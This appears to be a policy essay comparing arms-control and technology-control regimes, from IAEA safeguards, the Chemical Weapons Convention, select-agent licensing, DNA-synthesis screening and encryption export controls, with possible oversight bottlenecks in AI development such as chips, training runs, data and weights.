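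Inspectors can detect a violation, but other governments have to decide what to do about it. In North Korea, IAEA inspectors found evidence of cheating. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The agency asked to examine two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return, if North Korea asks, as one of the agency's aims.

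Libya bought centrifuge equipment and a weapon design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Western intelligence agencies uncovered the purchases, and Libya gave up the programme in December 2003. The IAEA had not detected the programme. Smuggling let Libya skip much of the difficult industrial work that would have made a home-grown programme conspicuous, although Libya was still far from being able to enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

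Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed the record of these and other nuclear agreements. He found that the older safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although each secret weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Safeguards combined with the Additional Protocol have had no known major failure. That is encouraging, but there have been few known attempts to cheat the combined system, and a successful secret programme would not appear in the record. Governments that plan to cheat may also decline to sign the Protocol.

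Baker also stresses how much inspectors depend on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, to find undeclared sites. The bottleneck makes declared material easy to follow, but finding a secret plant still takes investigation.

The system has political gaps too. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep nuclear weapons, and Baker counts another five states outside any non-proliferation treaty. Other governments can withdraw material from safeguards for permitted military uses, such as fuel for submarines. War can also interrupt inspections. In November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, the IAEA's director general reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but had not resumed full inspections.

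### How chemical inspections work

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. It bans making or keeping any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is on one of the convention's lists. For example, chlorine is legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb.

Inspectors can't check everyone's intentions, so the Convention also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them.

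| Group | Examples | What the Convention requires |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients, with few peaceful uses | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as medicine or protective research. |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in mustard gas | For most of these, countries declare plants that handle over one tonne a year, and inspections begin at ten tonnes. |
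| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a poison gas in the First World War | Countries declare plants that make over 30 tonnes a year, and inspections begin at 200 tonnes. |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | Countries declare most plants that make over 200 tonnes a year, and the OPCW may inspect them. |

The last group covers plants that have nothing to do with weapons but have equipment that could make them.

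In a routine inspection, the OPCW gives 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and five days' notice for a Schedule 3 plant or one in the last group. The team tours the site, compares the equipment and records with the declaration, and looks for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. It may take samples. The Convention lets companies protect trade secrets by negotiating what inspectors see, for example by covering a control panel that is irrelevant to the inspection. Chemical inspectors mostly check whether the plant appears to match the government's declaration, whereas nuclear inspectors try to account for each kilogram of material.

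Inspectors visit only a small share of chemical sites each year. The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections in 2019, the last full year before the pandemic, when roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. At that rate an average site would wait about 20 years for a visit, although inspectors visit the riskier plants more often. The Chemical Weapons Convention also limits how many inspections each country receives. A country with 1,000 plants in the two lower-risk groups receives at most 20 inspections of them in a year.

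Challenge inspections are meant to deal with secret sites. Any member state can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused government cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. On paper, this power goes further than any that nuclear inspectors have, but no government has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accusing government might have to reveal its intelligence sources, could face a counter-accusation, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

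The OPCW's clearest success has been with weapons that governments admitted to having. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Its record on undeclared weapons is much weaker:

- Libya joined in 2004 and declared a stockpile. After the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, the new government declared further mustard gas and munitions that he had hidden.
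- Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in attacks in 2017 and 2018. Member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.
- Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The next year someone used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, and Britain blamed the Russian state, which denies it.

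The Salisbury poisoning and the chlorine attacks show that chemical weapons have a poor bottleneck for inspection. The amount of poison an assassin needs is far below any inspection threshold. Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because too many waterworks and factories need it.

### How the two regimes score

| Test of a bottleneck | Nuclear material | Scheduled chemicals and the plants that make them |
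|---|---|---|
| Every relevant project needs it | Yes | Partly, because chlorine attacks need no scheduled chemical |
| Few actors hold it | Mostly, because few countries enrich uranium or reprocess fuel | No, because thousands of plants could be relevant |
| An overseer can see it | Yes at declared sites, with difficulty elsewhere | Partly, because a weapons laboratory can look like any other |
| An overseer can withhold it | Mostly, until a country can make its own | Partly, through export controls |
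| An overseer can measure it | Yes, though with large errors in big plants | Yes in bulk, but small amounts can still kill |

The chemical regime does poorly on most of the tests but has still been worthwhile. It gave governments a way to destroy their stockpiles under supervision, and it makes large-scale weapons production in a declared factory risky. It does much less to stop a small group or a determined government from making small amounts of poison in secret. A similar regime would therefore suit AI better if the dangerous projects are large.

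### What writers on AI take from the nuclear case

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose an AI inspectorate modelled on the IAEA, but most of those that discuss the idea also stress its limits. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead AI development, and the technology changes faster than international institutions do. Governments also disagree about AI's dangers, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about those of nuclear weapons.

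Other works borrow only the idea of controlling a physical input, with computer chips in place of uranium. Baker is fairly optimistic about this. Counting chips would resemble accounting for nuclear material, and he argues that the foreseeable problems of secrecy, cost and legal authority could become no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame. For that to happen, engineers would need to develop ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets, and governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early so that they could expand it later. Nuclear safeguards grew this way, from research reactors to every nuclear facility in a country.

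Baker's argument covers only AI training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, and he accepts that governments are probably less willing to take on the burdens of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons. Governments also strengthened nuclear inspections only after the shock of discovering Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. A weak inspection system for AI might stay weak for a long time before a similar shock, or the shock might be a disaster.

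In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison. They first object that AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology's most important geopolitical use is in weapons. This is a fair concern, because strict controls on AI would affect far more legitimate users. But chemistry is useful almost everywhere too, and inspectors still visit chemical plants. Having many uses makes a technology harder and more expensive to inspect, but doesn't rule inspection out.

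They also argue that AI has no input that a group of suppliers can keep from everyone else. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, rival manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms can do more with fewer of them. If so, AI fails the test that nuclear material most clearly passes. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, partly agree. Hatz notes that they accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that uranium has no equivalent of published model weights.

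Horowitz and Kahn's third objection is that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI becomes more valuable by degrees. I think this objection deserves more attention, because the whole safeguards system depends on a meaningful quantity.

The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount needed to make one nuclear weapon, as 8 kg. Inspectors use this figure to decide how many drums to measure and how often to return. Nobody has found an equivalent for AI. A government can set a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP, but a model just below the threshold is nearly as capable as one just above it.

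Hatz replies to such critics that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. We can learn from working out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and from failures in nuclear history. For example, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. On one reading, it did so because the plan would have preserved America's lead. A proposal that froze the current ranking of AI powers could fail for the same reason. This is a good argument for studying nuclear history, but it gives little support for copying the IAEA. Hatz also selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so their number is weak evidence of how many experts find the comparison convincing.

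Horowitz and Kahn prefer to adapt existing institutions and rely on standards, which puts them close to the defenders of sectoral regulation. Their models include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. But the Food and Drug Administration inspects factories and can keep a medicine off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe and effective. An AI regulator with similar powers would still need to know which developers to visit and what to examine.

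## What happens when the bottleneck is weak, as in biology and cryptography?

Nuclear inspectors can plan their work around the amount of material a bomb needs. Biology has no such amount, since a thief who steals a drop of bacterial culture can grow as much as he wants within days. Encryption was even harder to oversee, because the US government was trying to control software and published mathematics, which people can copy at almost no cost.

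### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 member states but no inspectors. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members, including Russia, have a veto.

When diplomats drafted the Biological Weapons Convention around 1970, the Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory. Western governments accepted a treaty without them, partly because many military planners thought germs made unreliable weapons. Inspections would also have been hard to design. The same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, many dangerous germs occur in nature, and a laboratory can destroy its stock before inspectors arrive and regrow it from one hidden vial.

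The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked at dozens of sites on diseases including anthrax, smallpox and plague, and the programme continued for about two decades after the signing. President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

In 1995, member states began negotiating a protocol to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted occasional visits to them, and an accusation could have led to a full investigation. The chairman circulated a complete compromise text in early 2001. That July, the United States rejected it, arguing that the visits would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets without catching cheats. In December, the American delegation proposed ending the negotiators'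 mandate, and the protocol talks never resumed. A working group has been discussing verification again since 2022.

The American objection had some merit. A government would not declare a secret weapons laboratory, and a clean report on its declared ones might falsely reassure other countries. But UN inspectors had recently uncovered a biological programme in Iraq. In the 1990s they learned, partly from foreign suppliers, that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors had sweeping powers because Iraq had just lost a war, and no government has offered similar powers in peacetime.

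### Licensing laboratories that hold listed germs

Governments can still inspect laboratories at home. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress required nearly every laboratory holding certain germs and toxins to register with the government. The Federal Select Agent Program enforces this requirement, which covers more than 80 germs and toxins. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) studies the programme for lessons about regulating AI.

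A laboratory that wants to work with a listed germ applies to one of two agencies, depending on whether the germ threatens people or agriculture. The FBI checks the backgrounds of the staff. The laboratory writes plans for preventing theft, protecting its workers and responding to accidents, and inspectors visit before it can start. They return at least every three years to decide whether to renew the registration, and make at least one other visit in between, often unannounced. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite a survey of about 2,250 violations, which found that unannounced inspections uncovered more of the high-risk ones. Two former officials told them that laboratories tidy up, and can fudge their data, before an announced inspection.

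The programme is unusual in regulating research as well as use. It does so because a germ can escape or be stolen long before anyone makes a product from it. Laboratories also need special permission for a few kinds of experiment, such as making a listed germ resistant to drugs. Between 2014 and 2021 they submitted 113 requests for experiments that might have needed this permission. Officials decided that 20 did, and refused eight of those.

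From 2003 to 2016 the programme suspended or revoked 10 registrations, and it had roughly 300 at the end of that period. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider this a fairly high proportion and conclude that the programme has probably made the country safer. The figures show that officials use their powers, but they don't measure how many accidents or thefts the programme prevented. The other main evidence is interviews with three former officials of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one of the two agencies that run the programme. All three thought registration worked well.

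Registration also burdens researchers. One interviewee's colleague faced a year's wait, and another interviewee knew a professor who avoided listed germs because of the paperwork. About 40% of researchers in surveys from 2004 and 2005 said they had spent research money on compulsory security upgrades. The evidence is mixed on whether these burdens have held back work on vaccines and treatments.

The programme's main weakness is that its list names only germs already known to be dangerous. Someone who makes an unlisted germ more dangerous may never come under the programme, yet Anderson-Samways and Acharya think engineered germs pose the greatest risk of catastrophe. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council considered replacing the list with a rule based on what a genetic sequence would do. It concluded that scientists were decades, and perhaps more than a century, away from predicting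 a sequence's effects reliably enough for regulation.

Canada requires a licence for potentially dangerous work beyond what is on its list, including work on engineered germs, and applicants have to assess the risks themselves. In the United States, the director of the National Institutes of Health said that a new policy treats some research as too risky to pursue, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). His example was dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a germ more harmful.

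Anderson-Samways and Acharya see the programme as a precedent for licensing AI development, but only for high-risk projects. They admit that some of their lessons for AI don't rest on evidence from the programme. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so an AI regulator would have at least as much trouble writing a list. Where nobody can reliably assess the risk, they suggest further measures, possibly including slowing or pausing development.

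### Checking orders for DNA

Since a regulator can't list every germ someone might engineer, biosecurity specialists have also looked for a material the engineer would need. Their best candidate is synthetic DNA. A virus is essentially a short genetic code in a protein shell, and companies will make DNA to order. In 2002 scientists built a poliovirus from such DNA, and private companies then began to develop safeguards, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

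In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how his company and other careful suppliers screen DNA orders. They first compare the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a worrying match, they look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many of these suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has a common procedure but relies on its members' good faith.

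Synthetic DNA does well on several tests of a bottleneck. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compares it with more than 200 other possible points for intervention, including laboratory equipment such as pipettes. Nearly every route to an engineered pandemic germ needs synthetic DNA, and an order for it shows what the customer wants as well as who the customer is, while a pipette order shows only who the customer is. About 200 companies worldwide can make DNA as long as a gene, of which 33% are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union.

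Screening was still not compulsory for everyone in the United States in November 2026. A 2024 framework had tied it to federal research funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health-preparedness agency. The White House replaced that framework on 5 November with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

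- check orders with software that the federal standards agency has tested;
- verify their customers and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. These machines may run only jobs that approved software has authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a supplier that serves only them has no duty to screen. A Senate bill described in Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* would require every supplier of synthetic genes to check both orders and customers, but neither it nor a House bill had passed by mid-November. In June 2026 the European Union, Britain and New Zealand were still planning or debating their own requirements.

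Some suppliers of synthetic DNA do not screen orders, some screen badly, and checking orders against a database of known threats is less reliable when AI has redesigned a sequence to look unfamiliar. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers. That probably understates how many screen, because a company can do so without advertising it. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so nobody knows how well screening would work against a real attacker.

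IFP argues that screening DNA orders can work without every supplier taking part, because an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks alerting the police with every order. Its modelling suggests that screening achieves very little until about half of suppliers do it and that the benefits then rise quickly, so IFP wants more than 80% to take part. This depends on attackers remaining unsure who screens. The new American policy may reduce that uncertainty, since grant-holders need to know which suppliers have certificates. Even perfect compliance in China, the United States and the European Union would cover only about 69% of the companies that make gene-length DNA, so other countries would need laws too.

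Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that trade could extend the rules abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers. IFP spoke to one supplier in Germany that had already switched to a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

### The attempt to control encryption

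Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was mostly a concern of governments. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to share a key. Banks and other businesses also began to need encryption. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, recounts how the National Security Agency (NSA) responded. The agency intercepts foreign communications and feared that it would no longer be able to read them. It tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineers' association that its cryptography symposium could break the law on arms exports. The press reported the warning, and Congress held hearings.

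The NSA then tried persuasion, and from 1979 it discussed its concerns openly with academics, who accepted a limited national security review of their work. Vermeer credits this agreement with the early success of the controls. The agreement broke down as businesses came to depend on encryption and felt shut out of the government's decisions.

The government classed strong encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to sell it abroad. In practice, many products for export could use only 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French student used about 120 workstations for eight days to break a message encrypted by Netscape's export browser. Netscape's American customers could have 128-bit keys, which the same computers would have needed about 7 × 10²⁴ years to break.

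People abroad could get strong encryption despite the export rules. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, and copies soon spread overseas through the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. The rules covered software but not printed books, so his supporters published the program's code as a book, which people in other countries could scan back into a computer.

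Since it could not keep strong encryption from spreading, the Clinton administration proposed in 1993 to supply it with a way in for the police. The Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls as follows:

1. The two phones agreed on a fresh key for the call.
2. The chip encrypted a copy of that key with another key, permanently built into the chip, and sent the result along with the call.
3. Two government agencies each held half of the chip's built-in key.
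4. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves, recover the key for the call and listen.

Civil liberties groups, scientists and technology companies objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone that the US government could tap. The scheme was also voluntary, so criminals could use something else. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that the receiving chip checked the copied key with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random forgeries until one passed, then make calls that the police could not decrypt. The government had abandoned the chip by 1996.

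By 2000 the government had also lifted most of its export controls on encryption, though it still reviewed some products and banned sales to countries under embargo. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council had concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks. The same year a federal court ruled that computer source code is speech protected by the Constitution, and an appeals court agreed in a separate case in 2000. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

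Vermeer judges that the controls very probably slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption. But determined users, who may have worried the NSA most, got it anyway. American companies lost some business to foreign rivals, and resentment of the NSA has lasted. The controls also weakened security at home. Engineers had built the weak export ciphers into common standards, and many systems kept supporting them long after the law changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using these ciphers. In 2023 researchers found a similar weakness in radios that police and emergency services use in many countries.

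Another surviving measure from the period, a 1994 law, requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with legal authority can tap calls. The companies don't have to decrypt what their customers have encrypted themselves, so the law gives police access to the network but doesn't control encryption.

### Lists, knowledge and suppliers

| Test of a bottleneck | Listed germs | Synthetic DNA | Encryption software |
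|---|---|---|---|
| Every relevant project needs it | No, because an engineered germ may not be on the list | Nearly, for engineered germs, but not for those found in nature | No, because people can write their own |
| Few actors hold it | Yes, a few hundred American laboratories | Partly, about 200 makers of gene-length DNA | No |
| An overseer can see it | Yes, in registered laboratories | Yes, if the supplier checks its orders | No, because copies cross borders unnoticed |
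| An overseer can withhold it | Mostly, though some occur in nature | Yes, until the supplier ships it | Only briefly, before someone publishes it |
| An overseer can measure it | Poorly, because germs multiply | Yes, though its effects can be hard to predict | Key length is measurable, but it says nothing about the user's purpose |

A list of regulated items works when it is short, the items are physical and people agree that they are dangerous. Anthrax is on such a list, so an inspector knows which laboratories to visit and what to look for in the freezer.

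Controlling knowledge has a much worse record, though it has partly worked where the people who had the knowledge agreed to hold back. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause certain genetic engineering experiments. Vermeer counts this as a success, because researchers widely observed the pause until attendees at a 1975 conference agreed on safety rules. The pause depended on trust, though, and the Soviet weapons programme was secret. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes. He had broken his country's rules, and other researchers had known of his plans and had not stopped him.

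Encryption is the closest of these cases to AI, because people can copy and publish model weights as they can encryption software. The comparison is weaker for training, since one programmer with an ordinary computer could write a strong encryption program, whereas a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. Vermeer therefore thinks nuclear-style governance may suit dangerous AI that needs large resources and physical equipment, and urges caution about copying the encryption controls.

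When nobody can control the knowledge, an overseer can sometimes monitor the suppliers people need to use it, such as DNA companies in biology. Rivera (2025), in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, calls the step from a digital design to physical material a critical checkpoint, but adds that it is one of the last and that overseers should consider earlier safeguards too. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

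This is a good argument for sectoral regulation of one serious danger from AI. A biosecurity agency that oversees DNA suppliers could stop a dangerous order without knowing which model, if any, had helped design it. The agency would offer no protection against a model that writes malicious code, because an attacker doesn't need a factory to make the code and can send it directly to the victim.

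## Does AI development have any step that everyone must pass through?

Steven Koonin thinks AI development has no step that everyone must pass through, or at least none that an inspector could use. In his Hoover Institution paper of June 2026, he argues that the International Atomic Energy Agency can do its work only because a nuclear programme has plants to visit, materials to count and traces to detect, and that AI development has nothing comparable.

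AI needs no rare material that a customs officer could seize. Its chips are on general sale, and anyone with a credit card can rent them through a cloud account. Researchers publish the main methods, such as the transformer (the design behind most large language models) and the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute and data. A finished model's weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy in seconds and send abroad. The work also looks ordinary from outside. Koonin writes that training a model with 70 billion weights on a rented cluster is indistinguishable from weather forecasting, and concludes that a bedroom or a bunker can now serve as a laboratory.

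Researchers who are more hopeful about inspection accept some of this. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellites can spot a data centre under construction but probably can't show whether it is for AI. Baker found no obvious AI equivalent of the uranium particles that reveal an enrichment plant.

The 70-billion-parameter model is a poor example of bedroom research, though. As a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. Training on 15 trillion tokens would therefore take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer rented 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run would last about six months. The cloud company would know who was paying for it, but might not know what it was for.

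Koonin is probably right that nobody would notice such a run from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, found that a site with the power of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. At about 10,000 H100s, the cooling equipment is conspicuous, and satellites can find most sites that nobody has tried to hide. But this run would use only about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ operations that triggered the American notification rule of 2023, so we can't infer much from it about the largest projects.

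### Ranking technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them

Koonin ranks nuclear, biological and AI development by how easy they are to detect. Nuclear weapons are the easiest because they need large industrial plants and special materials. Biological weapons are harder because they need no such plants, but there are other possible signs: a DNA supplier may recognise a dangerous order, large trials need many people or animals, and a government might vaccinate its own population before using a germ. AI is the hardest because a dangerous project looks like a commercial one. Koonin adds that AI is also weakening the checks on biological weapons.

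This ranking combines how easily an outsider can find a project with how easily they can tell what it is for. A frontier data centre is much easier to find than a room with a fermenter. The signs of biological weapons work are also less reliable than their middle ranking suggests, as the vast secret Soviet programme showed. Koonin's placement of AI is right for small projects, but large ones are arguably easier to find than biological projects and harder to interpret.

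*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, also ranks AI as harder to verify than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, because development happens in software. But the software for a frontier model has to run in a very large data center.

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, examines stage by stage how easily one government could tell another's civilian AI from its military AI. He finds that the inputs to a model reveal little about its purpose. Algorithms are the least informative, and data is only slightly better. Compute is the most promising of the three, although a cluster that models the climate could also run simulations for military planners.

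### Methods and the people who know them

An inspector could look for dangerous research instead of dangerous machines. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 measures that might help governments enforce a ban on some AI research, though some of the measures are not ready to use. He bases the ban on a draft treaty he helped write, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would stop work on more capable general-purpose models but allow safe, narrow ones.

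At a company that has declared itself to inspectors, an AI system could screen the company's code, experiment logs and research documents. It would report only possible violations, so the inspectors would not see trade secrets. The inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted everything and that nobody could trick the screening system.

Elsewhere, inspectors would have little to look at. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations required less computing power than eight H100s provide, or roughly 10²¹ operations in total. That total is a hundred-thousandth of the American notification threshold, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s.

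Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance the frontier eventually need more compute, which makes them easier to notice. By then, however, the inspector is monitoring compute rather than the methods themselves. Nobody can control a method once it is public, as the American government learned with encryption. Leading developers do keep some newer methods secret, but an employee can take them to another company, or a hacker can steal them.

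Skilled people are a better candidate, because there are fewer of them. Scher estimates that roughly tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. The number could be a few thousand if it includes only technical staff at the leading companies, or tens of millions if it includes every software engineer. Inspectors could interview the most relevant researchers and ask several employees from different divisions to sign statements that no banned work is under way. They could also pay informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

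These methods could work well in a company whose employees can speak to outsiders. They would be much weaker against a secret government project, because the government could choose loyal staff and keep their names from inspectors. A headcount is also a poor measure of what a team can build. Sastry and colleagues point out that measures such as citation counts favour older researchers, and that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a government can control people's work.

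AI may also replace many of these researchers. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any such treaty takes effect. Monitoring those systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to find than human researchers.

### Training data

Data is attractive as a checkpoint mainly because an overseer could act before the developer uses any compute. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) argues that a model is extremely unlikely to reveal a particular person's social security number, for example, if the number was never in its training data. Governments could also extend their existing laws on sensitive data to AI.

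For general-purpose models, though, data is a poor bottleneck. Developers take much of it from the internet, where a download for training looks like any other download. An inspector inside a company could read its list of sources and its contracts with publishers, but would learn nothing about undeclared projects. Developers can also generate training data with their existing models, which requires no outside supplier.

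New data about dangerous viruses may be an exception. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data. The model then did badly when tested on predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. Some researchers who worked on the paper later trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people. It became better at predicting human viral sequences it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

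The experiment suggests that the missing data mattered. It also shows that leaving data out offers little protection once other people can get it and add it back. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore concentrate on controlling newly created data before it reaches the public. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What an AI system could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data and would carry no restrictions |
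| 1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread to new species, survive in the environment or avoid detection |
| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, evade immunity or resist treatment |
| 4 | How to make viruses with pandemic potential worse in these ways than their known natural forms |

For the most sensitive data, researchers would send their code to a secure computer system and take away only results that someone had checked. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data, the weights would have to stay on that system. An inspector could see who had used the data and when. A laboratory that had just produced the data might be the only one that had it.

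This meets several criteria for a bottleneck, but only for a narrow kind of model. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are especially important, but acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. If that approach keeps improving, withholding the measurements will achieve less. These controls, like screening DNA orders, would suit a biosecurity agency.

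### Stored weights

Every trained model has weights, and at first only its developer holds them. An inspector could check where the developer stores the weights, who has access to them and whether the security is adequate. The inspector could also take a digital fingerprint of the weights to confirm that the developer deployed the same model it tested. But even a slight change to the weights would alter the fingerprint, so it would not identify a copy that someone had trained a little further.

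Undeclared copies of a model are extremely hard to find. At two bytes per weight, Koonin's 70-billion-parameter model would take up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying it in seconds would need an unusually fast connection, but at 10 gigabits per second it would still take less than two minutes. Stealing a copy also leaves the original in place.

Inspectors also can't learn much about what the model can do from the file alone, so someone has to run the model and test it. Koonin wants public funding for interpretability research, which tries to determine what a model has learned by studying its internal workings. If that research succeeds, inspectors will learn much more from weights they can already reach, but they still won't be able to find copies they don't know about.

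### Ten candidates compared

The table takes a relevant project to be one that trains a frontier model. A broader definition would weaken nearly every row.

| Candidate | Does every relevant project need it? | Do few actors hold it? | Can an overseer see it? | Can an overseer withhold it? | Can an overseer measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Yes | No, anyone can read the papers | No, small experiments leave little trace | No, copies remain after a paper is gone | Partly, by how much compute a method saves |
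| Skilled staff | Yes, until AI can do the research | Partly, perhaps tens of thousands of people | Partly, but secret projects can hide their staff | Partly, through visas and employment rules | No, a headcount doesn't show skill |
| Training data | Yes | No, except for some new laboratory data | Poorly, because downloads look alike | Only before publication | Partly, but volume doesn't show what a model will learn |
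| Electricity | Yes | No, all industry uses it | Partly, but smelters also draw a large, steady supply | Partly, because a site can generate its own | Yes |
| Chips | Yes | Yes, very few companies make the best ones | Yes in large clusters, poorly in small ones | Mostly, until a buyer has them | Yes |
| Training run | Yes, though a developer can build on another's weights | Yes, because few can afford one | Partly, because the building is visible but the computation isn't | Yes, if the overseer can cut off the chips | Yes, in FLOP |
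| Stored weights | Yes | Yes, until release or theft | No, unless the holder declares them | Only while the developer has every copy | Poorly, because file size doesn't show ability |
| Developer company | Mostly, but a government could run its own project | Yes | Yes, if it operates openly | Partly, because a licence binds only within one jurisdiction | Partly, by its spending on research |
| Release | No, because staff can use a model internally | Yes, few developers have a frontier model to release | Yes, if it is public | Only beforehand, and only within the overseer's jurisdiction | Partly, by counting users or downloads |
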